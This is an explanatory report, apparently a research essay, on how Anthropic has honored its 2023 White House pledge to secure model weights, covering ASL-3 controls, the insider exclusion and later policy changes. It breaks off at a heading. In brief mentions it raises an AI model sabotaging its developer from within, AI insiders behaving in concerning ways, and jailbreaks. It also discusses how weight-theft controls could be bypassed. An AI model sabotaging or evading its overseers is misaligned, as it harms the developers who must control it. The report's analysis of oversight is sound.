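# How Anthropic kept its 2023 White House pledge to secure unreleased model weights

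## What did Anthropic promise in July 2023, and does the promise still stand?

On July 21, 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, joined Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. In the third, the companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft by outside hackers or their own employees. The pledge is not a law or a contract, and the companies intended it to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

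### Why weights need guarding

A large language model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, plus a comparatively small amount of code to run them. Copying the numbers takes almost none of the enormous computing power needed to find them. People who use Claude send text to servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run and never receive the files, so Anthropic can block a request, close an account or change the model. Someone who steals a copy can run the model privately and outside these controls, retrain it to answer requests that Claude would refuse, and pass it on to others, and Anthropic has no way to recall the copy.

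The White House gave a similar reason in the fact sheet it issued with the pledge, describing weights as the most important part of an AI system. The companies agreed that weights should be "released only when intended" and after considering the security risks. The policy database AGORA reproduces the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

That phrase also helps clarify what "unreleased" means in the pledge. The fact sheet applies "released" to the weights themselves, not to the product, and Anthropic has not released Claude's weights even when anyone can use the model through a website. On this reading, the pledge covers the Claude models on sale as well as those in development.

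How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. The usual yardstick comes from the research institute RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional attackers who are opportunistic, and who spend moderate effort or pick no particular target.
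- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The scale came out a year after the pledge, so the companies did not promise to reach any particular level on it. They named insiders as a threat but did not say which other attackers they had to keep out.

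### What the companies promised

The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". It includes four duties. Companies will treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, especially with regard to hacking and insider risks. They will limit access to people "whose job function requires it" and set up a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning some way to notice that a person with legitimate access is stealing, leaking or tampering. They will also store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to make an unsanctioned release less likely.

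The access rule is the easiest of these to test, since an auditor could compare the list of people who can reach the weights with the list of people who need to. The others are harder to test. Nobody defined "robust" or "appropriately". The detection program only has to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company that guarded its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still technically comply. The pledge's title is weaker still, because a company can "invest" in security without achieving much.

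Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they tried to score companies against the pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They judged that the text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they wrote their own test. For weights, they asked three yes-or-no questions, about the secure environment, the insider program and the access limit. They didn't ask separately about intellectual property, which seems reasonable because the White House text introduces the access limit and the insider program as part of treating weights as core intellectual property.

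The pledge also applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, read this as covering only the next generation of models. Taken literally, the pledge did not cover the weights the companies already had. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the frontier in 2023 or to one that moves with each new release. If the frontier moves, a company that trails the leader could keep its best model outside the pledge indefinitely. The list of 2023 models suggests a fixed frontier instead, and all of Anthropic's present models are well past it.

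Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the commitment on weights under the same title. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had itself built so far. It is unclear whether the new wording binds the original seven companies. The difference is small for Anthropic because the September version would add models stronger than Claude 2 but weaker than GPT-4, and that range stopped mattering long ago.

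More important, the companies set no date for finishing any of the work on weights, though they said they were making the commitments immediately, and they agreed to no audit or penalty. Wang and colleagues say the lack of any monitoring mechanism is a key design flaw, and they recommend that future pledges include something like a public report after six months. They also concede that the companies never promised to publish evidence on weight security, and that complete openness about defenses could weaken them. So Anthropic could be keeping this promise in full while giving the public little proof of it.

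The pledge might be legally enforceable in one way. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as such in the past. A case about weights would probably be hard to bring because words like "robust" are vague, but since the pledge is public, a regulator could still cite it against a company.

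### The pledge on Anthropic's own website

The companies made their commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, while its executive order on AI was still in preparation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues observe that the revocation did not undo the commitments.

A few weeks later, a change to Anthropic's website raised the question of whether the company still considered itself bound. Anthropic had earlier published a page on its voluntary commitments, which MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* describes as detailing 72 promises made over 16 months. Anthropic then renamed the page the Transparency Hub, which it announced on February 27, 2025, according to Plushcap's index of company blogs. On March 6, People of Color in Tech published *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To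 Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The article reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, had noticed that the 2023 White House commitments were gone from the Hub, while a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse was still there.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. Two facts support this account. The deletion came to light about a week after the relaunch, when an editing mistake would be most likely, and the pledge was back on the page by August. The August 28, 2025 edition lists it fourth among eight voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025).

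It is harder to find out which safeguards Anthropic counts toward the pledge. The Hub lists "Related Commitments" under most groups of practices. The earliest edition to compare is labeled November 19, 2024, but at least some of its text is newer, because it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that began in February 2025. In that edition, Anthropic (2024) also lists the White House pledge fourth but links none of its security measures to the pledge. The section "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" cites only the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a set of voluntary principles from the G7 countries. So does the section on two-party control, the rule that nobody can access a model without a second person's approval.

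Anthropic also does not claim that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, fulfils the White House commitment. The RSP contains Anthropic's main security standards for weights. Anthropic relates it to the G7 code and to two pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Little of this had changed by July 23, 2026. Anthropic still ties the RSP to the G7 code and the Seoul pledges, and two-party control to the G7 code alone. Its cybersecurity section now also cites the Trusted Tech Alliance. No safeguard in this edition has a tag for the 2023 pledge.

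Anthropic most likely tagged the newer, broader G7 code and left the older pledge to the list at the end. The G7 code has its own commitment on securing weights, and Anthropic explains at the top of the Hub that its commitments overlap a good deal. The missing tags shouldn't be read as a quiet withdrawal, because the August 2025 edition had none for security either and still listed the pledge by name. Without the tags, readers who want to know how Anthropic meets the third commitment have to work out for themselves which parts of the Hub apply.

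The heading of the Hub's cybersecurity section originally named insider threats, although none of the six practices under it was a program for detecting insiders. In the July 2026 edition, the heading is just "Cybersecurity Safeguards". The change matters because Anthropic had cited the older section in its April 2025 response to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire on the G7 code. Asked whether it had an insider threat detection program, Anthropic referred readers to that section and to the Hub's section on risk assessment, which leads to the RSP. Since the cybersecurity section listed no such program, only the RSP could show whether Anthropic had one.

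### California's law and the clause on duration

According to the White House text, the companies intend to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. No American law came close to meeting that condition for more than two years, until California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

Anthropic supported the law. According to the outline of the company's post in Plushcap's *December 2025 Summaries* (2025), the law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, a practice that had been voluntary. Under the statute, a large developer's framework must describe the cybersecurity practices it uses to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The developer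 must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presents it as the document for complying with SB 53 and other regulation. According to Anthropic, the framework covers how the company protects model weights, responds to safety incidents, and addresses dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. Anthropic keeps the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy on what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require.

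For weights alone, there is a decent case that SB 53 has replaced the pledge. It covers the same asset, addresses theft by both insiders and outsiders, and carries penalties that the White House never obtained. But it requires a developer to describe its practices and follow them, without dictating what they must be. Unlike the pledge, it doesn't restrict access to people who need the weights for their work or require an insider-detection program. A developer that commits to little in its framework could therefore comply with SB 53 and still fall short of what it told the White House.

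The clause's wording supports the same reading. It sets one end date for all of "these voluntary commitments", and SB 53 doesn't cover several of the eight, such as watermarking and research on bias. The White House also wrote of pursuing bipartisan legislation, which suggests it had an act of Congress in mind more than a state law. But a company could argue that each commitment lapses separately once a law covers its subject, and no one is responsible for settling the question.

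The promise still seems to stand. Clark's statement that Anthropic follows the commitments predates SB 53, so it can't be evidence of what the company thinks of the law's effect. But when Anthropic describes its compliance framework, it doesn't claim that the law has released it from the pledge.

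## What protections has Anthropic built, and do they cover insiders?

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic writes that the policy "helps satisfy" its White House commitments, but doesn't specify which of the eight. Anthropic's Transparency Hub doesn't connect the policy with the pledge. The commitment on weights is an obvious candidate because the policy sets two security standards for protecting them, ASL-2 and ASL-3 (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"). ASL-3 is much stronger, but since May 2025 it has not aimed to stop employees who can access the systems that handle weights.

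### The baseline

Until May 2025, Anthropic deployed all its models under ASL-2. The ASL-2 Security Standard requires a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Most of its requirements are ordinary corporate security, such as vendor reviews, visitor logs, staff training and disk encryption. Two bear more directly on the pledge. Anthropic must control copies of weights on its networks and store them only on approved, restricted systems, and it must run an insider risk program that ties access to job roles.

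ASL-2 still matters because Anthropic doesn't apply ASL-3 to every model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic report on its models' dangers that the RSP now requires, Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as a major commercial model that does not need ASL-3 protections. The pledge also covers Haiku 4.5's weights.

### What Anthropic added for ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The RSP requires the stronger standard in that case, so Anthropic applied it without having established that the model needed it.

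The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal hacking groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and state programs that run broad, untargeted attacks. The requirement excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

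Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new controls. They address the stages of a theft, from breaking into an employee's laptop or a supplier's software, to gaining wider access, to copying the weights out.

Two-party control restricts access to the weights. An employee who needs them has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. As long as the second person takes the review seriously, neither an employee acting alone nor an attacker who takes over one employee's account should be able to reach the weights. Anthropic discussed this control publicly in July 2023, the month of the pledge.

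Other controls protect the machines and code around the weights. Employee devices run only software on an approved list (binary allowlisting). Anthropic says only that this and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". In the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, engineers must cryptographically sign every code change, some changes need extra reviewers, and designated teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes.

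The most unusual control is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure systems that hold weights. Weight files are very large, so a low limit makes copying them slow and gives the security team more time to spot and block the traffic. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic publishes neither the exact size of its weights nor its bandwidth limit, though its February 2026 Risk Report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte".

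A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, would cut the copying time from 18.5 days to under five. Slowing the copying also helps only if somebody notices it, and a network limit doesn't stop someone who can carry the weights out on a drive. In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough yet. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

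Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or security-adjacent roles, just within the roughly 5–10% the standard expects. A year earlier, it had said that around 8% worked on security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow. The two counts may use different definitions, and a smaller share of a fast-growing company can still be more people, but the new figure is little evidence of a surge in security hiring.

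Anthropic held several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which cover a company's general security practices. Third-party auditors had also examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements. Reviewing a design is easier than showing that the controls work every day, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

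### The list that never appeared

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic promised that once RAND released its report on securing weights, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 security measures it had implemented. The report came out in May 2024, and critics later pointed out that Anthropic had never published the list.

Anthropic instead published a list of plans. The October 2024 entry in its log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) gives "non-binding descriptions" of future safeguards, with 17 items on security. These include fake model weights to bait intruders, research tools that don't give direct access to weights, and a "structured insider threat program" that would encourage staff to report risks. The May 2025 report shows that Anthropic put several of the plans into practice, including two-party control and allowlisting. The insider program isn't among the measures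 the report describes, but Anthropic cautions that the report doesn't cover them all.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Its next Risk Report again lists ten. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help thieves, but nobody can tell from the public version how complete any particular control is.

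### The employees ASL-3 leaves out

In version 2.1 of the RSP, which took effect in March 2025, Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk". The only insiders that ASL-3 safeguards did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means skilled employees working for a foreign government.

Anthropic changed this in version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. It now promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, and excluded state-compromised and "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has neither.

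These labels are misleading because the definition depends only on access, not skill. An engineer with no espionage skills counts as sophisticated if they can file an access request. Despite the exclusion, two-party control still restricts these employees, but Anthropic no longer aims to be highly protected against them, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in the policy's changelog and gave its reasons there. For weapons, it worried mainly about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applies to models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly concerned about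 a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stealing weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the day after the ASL-3 launch. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant or said how many employees could access those systems. He argued that if the phrase covers everyone who can work with weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff.

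He also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders. Criminal groups commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop a hacker using an engineer's account. This seems right, though some of Anthropic's controls are meant for this situation. A hacker with one stolen account still needs a second person's approval, and the network rule in the 2026 list should make stolen credentials useless from the hacker's own machines. Neither measure helps much if the hacker controls the employee's laptop during an approved session.

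Greenblatt disagreed with Anthropic's reasons too. He argued that thieves might take a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. He also argued that a model able to automate a junior researcher's job would be useful to a less careful developer, no matter who stole it. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic's reasoning about weapons than about AI research. He also noted that other companies had made worse security commitments.

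Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic may have been out of compliance before it changed the policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it, so Anthropic may have broken that requirement if its controls met the new standard but not the old one. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. No public evidence settles whether Anthropic was out of compliance.

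In May 2025, Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that the risks did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it gave a different reason, saying that defending against them and against the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but the second makes it more plausible that Anthropic narrowed the standard partly because it could not meet the broader one. According to ai.rud.is, the exclusion remained in August 2026, when Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

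### Are cloud providers insiders?

Some of the people near the weights work for other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have AI businesses of their own, offer Claude through their clouds, so copies of the weights run in their data centers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that this violated Anthropic's RSP.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exception for teams at cloud providers. With a senior executive's backing, such a team could get physical access to the servers that run Claude, and he thought a competent one could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection it probably didn't have, though he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around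 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. The May 2025 report partly supports him, since it says partners must implement equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approval and protection against insider threats. But in Habryka's scenario the partner's executives are behind the theft, and they are best placed to get around the partner's controls.

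Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first answered differently, writing that the May 14 change had put Habryka's scenario outside the RSP because "insider" can mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. He also doubted that executives at the cloud companies would support such a theft. Habryka responded that almost nobody reading the policy would count a cloud company's staff as Anthropic's insiders. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000.

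Karnofsky thought that was far too high, and said he had been thinking only of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. On this narrower reading, a data center worker who can touch the servers but has no permission to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 does have to stop them. Karnofsky's impression was that it does stop them, but he said this wasn't his call and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

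That left a technical disagreement about whether physical access is enough to steal the weights. Another participant pointed to Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that even its own operators cannot read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka countered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections, and that Anthropic had published a paper on stronger safeguards that most data centers still lacked. Nobody produced evidence about the servers that run Claude.

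Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. But Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights".

### How the controls match the pledge

Anthropic has described at least one protection that fits each of the four duties in the White House commitment:

| Duty in the pledge | Closest protections | Main gap or uncertainty |
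|---|---|---|
| Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property | ASL-3 controls designed around weight theft | Some models have only ASL-2 protection |
| Limit access to people whose jobs require it | Role-based access; two-party control with a stated reason and an expiry time | Anthropic doesn't publish how many people can request access |
| Run a robust program to detect insider threats | Insider risk program under ASL-2; monitoring of access to weights; alerts for unusual activity | ASL-3's security target leaves out employees who can get access |
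| Keep weights in an appropriately secure environment | Egress limits; separated networks; restricted storage; equivalent controls at partners | The egress limits are secret, and the dispute over cloud providers is unresolved |

The pledge and ASL-3 differ most on insiders. The pledge calls for insider threat detection and makes no exception for people with access to weights, who are best placed to steal them. ASL-3 excludes these people from the attackers that Anthropic aims to be highly protected against.

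Anthropic could still have an insider program despite the exclusion, because a company can watch for theft by its engineers without being confident of stopping it. The pledge requires only detection. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that its security team monitors servers and employee devices with systems "oriented toward catching outside cyberattackers and malicious human insiders". This is more direct evidence of insider detection than anything on the Transparency Hub, but Anthropic gives no test results showing how well those systems catch people.

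An incident in April 2026 offers a little evidence about people with more limited access. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not access any weights.

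## What security does Anthropic ask of the industry, and what does it promise for itself?

Anthropic has called for industry-wide security rules since the week of the White House pledge. Over that time, it has become less willing to promise improvements to its own security. Since February 2026 it has recommended that all developers of the most dangerous models defend them against state intelligence services, but it says it can't commit to doing so alone.

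### The recommendations of 2023

Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023) on July 25, four days after the pledge. The paper argued that AI companies needed to protect their models and research far better than companies usually protect commercial technology. Its main recommendation was two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. No employee would have permanent access to critical systems. Anthropic said even young companies without large budgets could do this.

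Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards agency, and SLSA, which covers the software supply chain. Together, these would create a chain of custody linking a deployed model to the company that built it. The chain of custody mainly helps against tampering, while two-party control also makes theft harder.

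Anthropic wanted the government to start with purchasing rules. A 2021 executive order had led to federal procurement guidelines, and software companies invested heavily in meeting the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to keep their contracts. Anthropic proposed similar rules for AI companies and cloud providers that sell to the government. Since American clouds host many frontier models, it expected these rules to reach most of the market before any regulation did. It also wanted AI treated somewhat like critical infrastructure, as financial services are, so that companies and agencies could share information about attackers.

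These proposals were more specific than the pledge. Anthropic said it "is implementing" them but gave no date for finishing. In May 2025 it reported two-party control over access to weights, which is only part of what it had recommended.

### The law Anthropic proposed in 2026

In December 2025, when explaining its support for California's SB 53, Anthropic said it had long advocated a federal framework. It published a detailed proposal in June 2026. In a summary of the proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that AI was advancing so quickly that transparency alone was no longer enough.

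The full proposal, which Anthropic (2026) calls its Advanced AI Framework, would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These companies would have to maintain a security program covering weights, the computers that train and run models, partners' access, and internal development. It would have to be "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise". This goes further than SB 53, which doesn't set a standard for security. Independent evaluators and others with privileged access to models would need suitable security too.

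Anthropic would also classify the theft of weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". A developer would have to report it to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that would make a reasonable company believe it had happened. The agency would pass reports to other federal agencies and national laboratories. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, so the public might not hear about a theft for a long time, if at all.

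Developers would do most of the checking themselves. They would regularly test their own defenses, including those against insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. The agency could ask for detailed documents. Anthropic supports trials of government-run tests, but only "as the field matures". Independent evaluators would review each company's risk assessment and gather information about its safeguards, which is less than a full security audit.

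The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Anthropic lists civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but not for having poor security. A regulator could punish a company for lying about its defenses, but would have less power over one that honestly described a mediocre program. It might still be able to act if a risk assessment found that the company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

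The security provisions also don't mention two-party control or any RAND level. Specific controls can become outdated, which is a reason to leave them out of a law. But "robust" is no clearer here than in the White House pledge, and Anthropic's proposal relies on a future agency to define it.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its own policy

In May 2025 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that approach on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

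The July 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps this split. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or once it can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

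Under the SL4 recommendation, developers would only need to defend against plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If rival countries joined such a regime, their developers would not have to treat one another as threats.

For AI that can automate research, Anthropic also recommends safeguards against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". The safeguards are meant to prevent more than theft, since an executive with access to an unrestricted internal model could do a lot of damage without copying its weights. Even so, the recommendation contrasts sharply with the insider exclusion in ASL-3.

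Anthropic's main reason for not committing to these recommendations is competition. It argues that if it paused to build stronger defenses while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic also cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible". That is a weak argument against committing to SL4, the level Anthropic recommends.

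Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more relevant argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment by creating enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had could have forced the company to stop.

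Karnofsky wasn't sure that protecting weights deserved so much priority. He thought the push for ASL-3 had built up Anthropic's security capacity, but that focusing on a few measures, especially egress limits, may have led the company to neglect many small, "unsexy" improvements.

Karnofsky also described confusion over what ASL-3 required. Some people thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorized access from stealing weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover those employees. He called the achievable interpretation "not very ambitious" and thought Anthropic probably met it even without egress limits. The 2025 exclusion therefore looks less minor than Anthropic said, because it settled this disagreement in favor of the easier interpretation.

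### Have goals replaced commitments?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the industry needs to do to keep risks low. Mowshowitz argued that if Anthropic does less than it recommends, its safeguards are insufficient by its own account.

This is mostly right, though Anthropic could reply that one company meeting the recommendations wouldn't make the industry safe either. That is a better reason not to pause than not to promise SL4 by some later date.

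Williams and Freund, of the AI governance institute GovAI, agreed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic had "weakened future security commitments", since SL4 was now only a recommendation. But they pointed out that the company hadn't lowered its existing protections. The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. They said Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

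Anthropic does make some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make that case, it will match their overall safety, even if that requires a delay. And if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

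Mowshowitz noticed that these promises leave out the situation he considered most likely, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. Anthropic has since added that it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this does not constrain it much.

Williams and Freund became more positive because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky answered that public goals can work without the threat of a pause. He said missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He conceded that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training models, but thought more realistic goals could make up for it.

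### The Frontier Safety Roadmap so far

Those goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the RSP has required since February 2026. Anthropic says that they are not hard commitments, but that it will report its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The security goals give some early evidence of how this works in practice.

Anthropic began with "moonshot" research into defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's Roadmap, the first step was to choose one to three projects by April 1, 2026. Two of the candidates would have addressed insiders directly, but Anthropic chose neither as a moonshot. One was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, and the other was a system in which even researchers would work with models through an interface, without access to the raw weights.

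Anthropic chose to build a small-scale version of its research environment under extreme security and to develop a method for proving which weights had produced a given output. The first phase of the secure environment, an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on May 15. On May 5, Anthropic postponed that deadline to September 30 to put more resources into general hardening. It also said it had become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

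On October 19 Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of this project. It had completed the inventory and built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would slow its work. But it hadn't focused on matching physical security, which the project was supposed to include. The judgment seems fair for the first phase but generous for the whole project. Anthropic was also more optimistic about isolation than it had been in May, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

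The second project met its original September 30 deadline. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its live systems come from a specific set of weights. During the project, it also began cryptographically signing all internal traffic of tokens (the units of text that models process), which caught one harmless glitch. The technique could reveal that someone had altered or swapped a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one.

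Two other security goals were still open in October:

- By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI.
- By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that would harden its internal systems. In October it added goals for platform security and for the physical security of data centers, since it is building more of its own.

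The central records are especially relevant to the pledge's duty to detect insider threats. The goal of keeping them suggests that Anthropic still saw important gaps more than three years after the pledge, though it doesn't imply that the company has no detection program.

### Comparing the two sets of standards

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most for the most capable models:

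| Subject | What Anthropic recommends for everyone | What Anthropic plans or promises for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Access to critical systems | Two-party control over all systems used to build and run frontier models | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which includes two-party control over weights |
| AI that helps novices make known weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or better |
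| AI that replaces scarce weapons experts | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3, covering more uses of the model |
| AI that automates AI research | Roughly SL4 | Moonshot security research, with no promised RAND level |
| Insiders at companies with such AI | Safeguards that restrict even the chief executive | Central records and AI monitoring for misconduct |
| Disclosure | A general public description, with details for a government agency on request | Regular Risk Reports with redactions |

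Anthropic promises stronger security than it asks of others for AI that helps novices make known weapons, but less security than it asks of others for the two more dangerous kinds of AI.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but its examples don't include the general hardening due that July. Anthropic could therefore still be several months from fixing known weaknesses when it reaches the point at which it recommends SL4.

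## What have outsiders been able to check?

Outsiders have checked what Anthropic discloses about protecting Claude's weights, but they have had little chance to check how well the protections work. The most thorough study graded companies on their public documents. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more detail and some frank admissions, but Anthropic writes them and decides what to redact. There appears to be no published test in which an outsider tried to steal the weights.

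### How researchers scored the pledge

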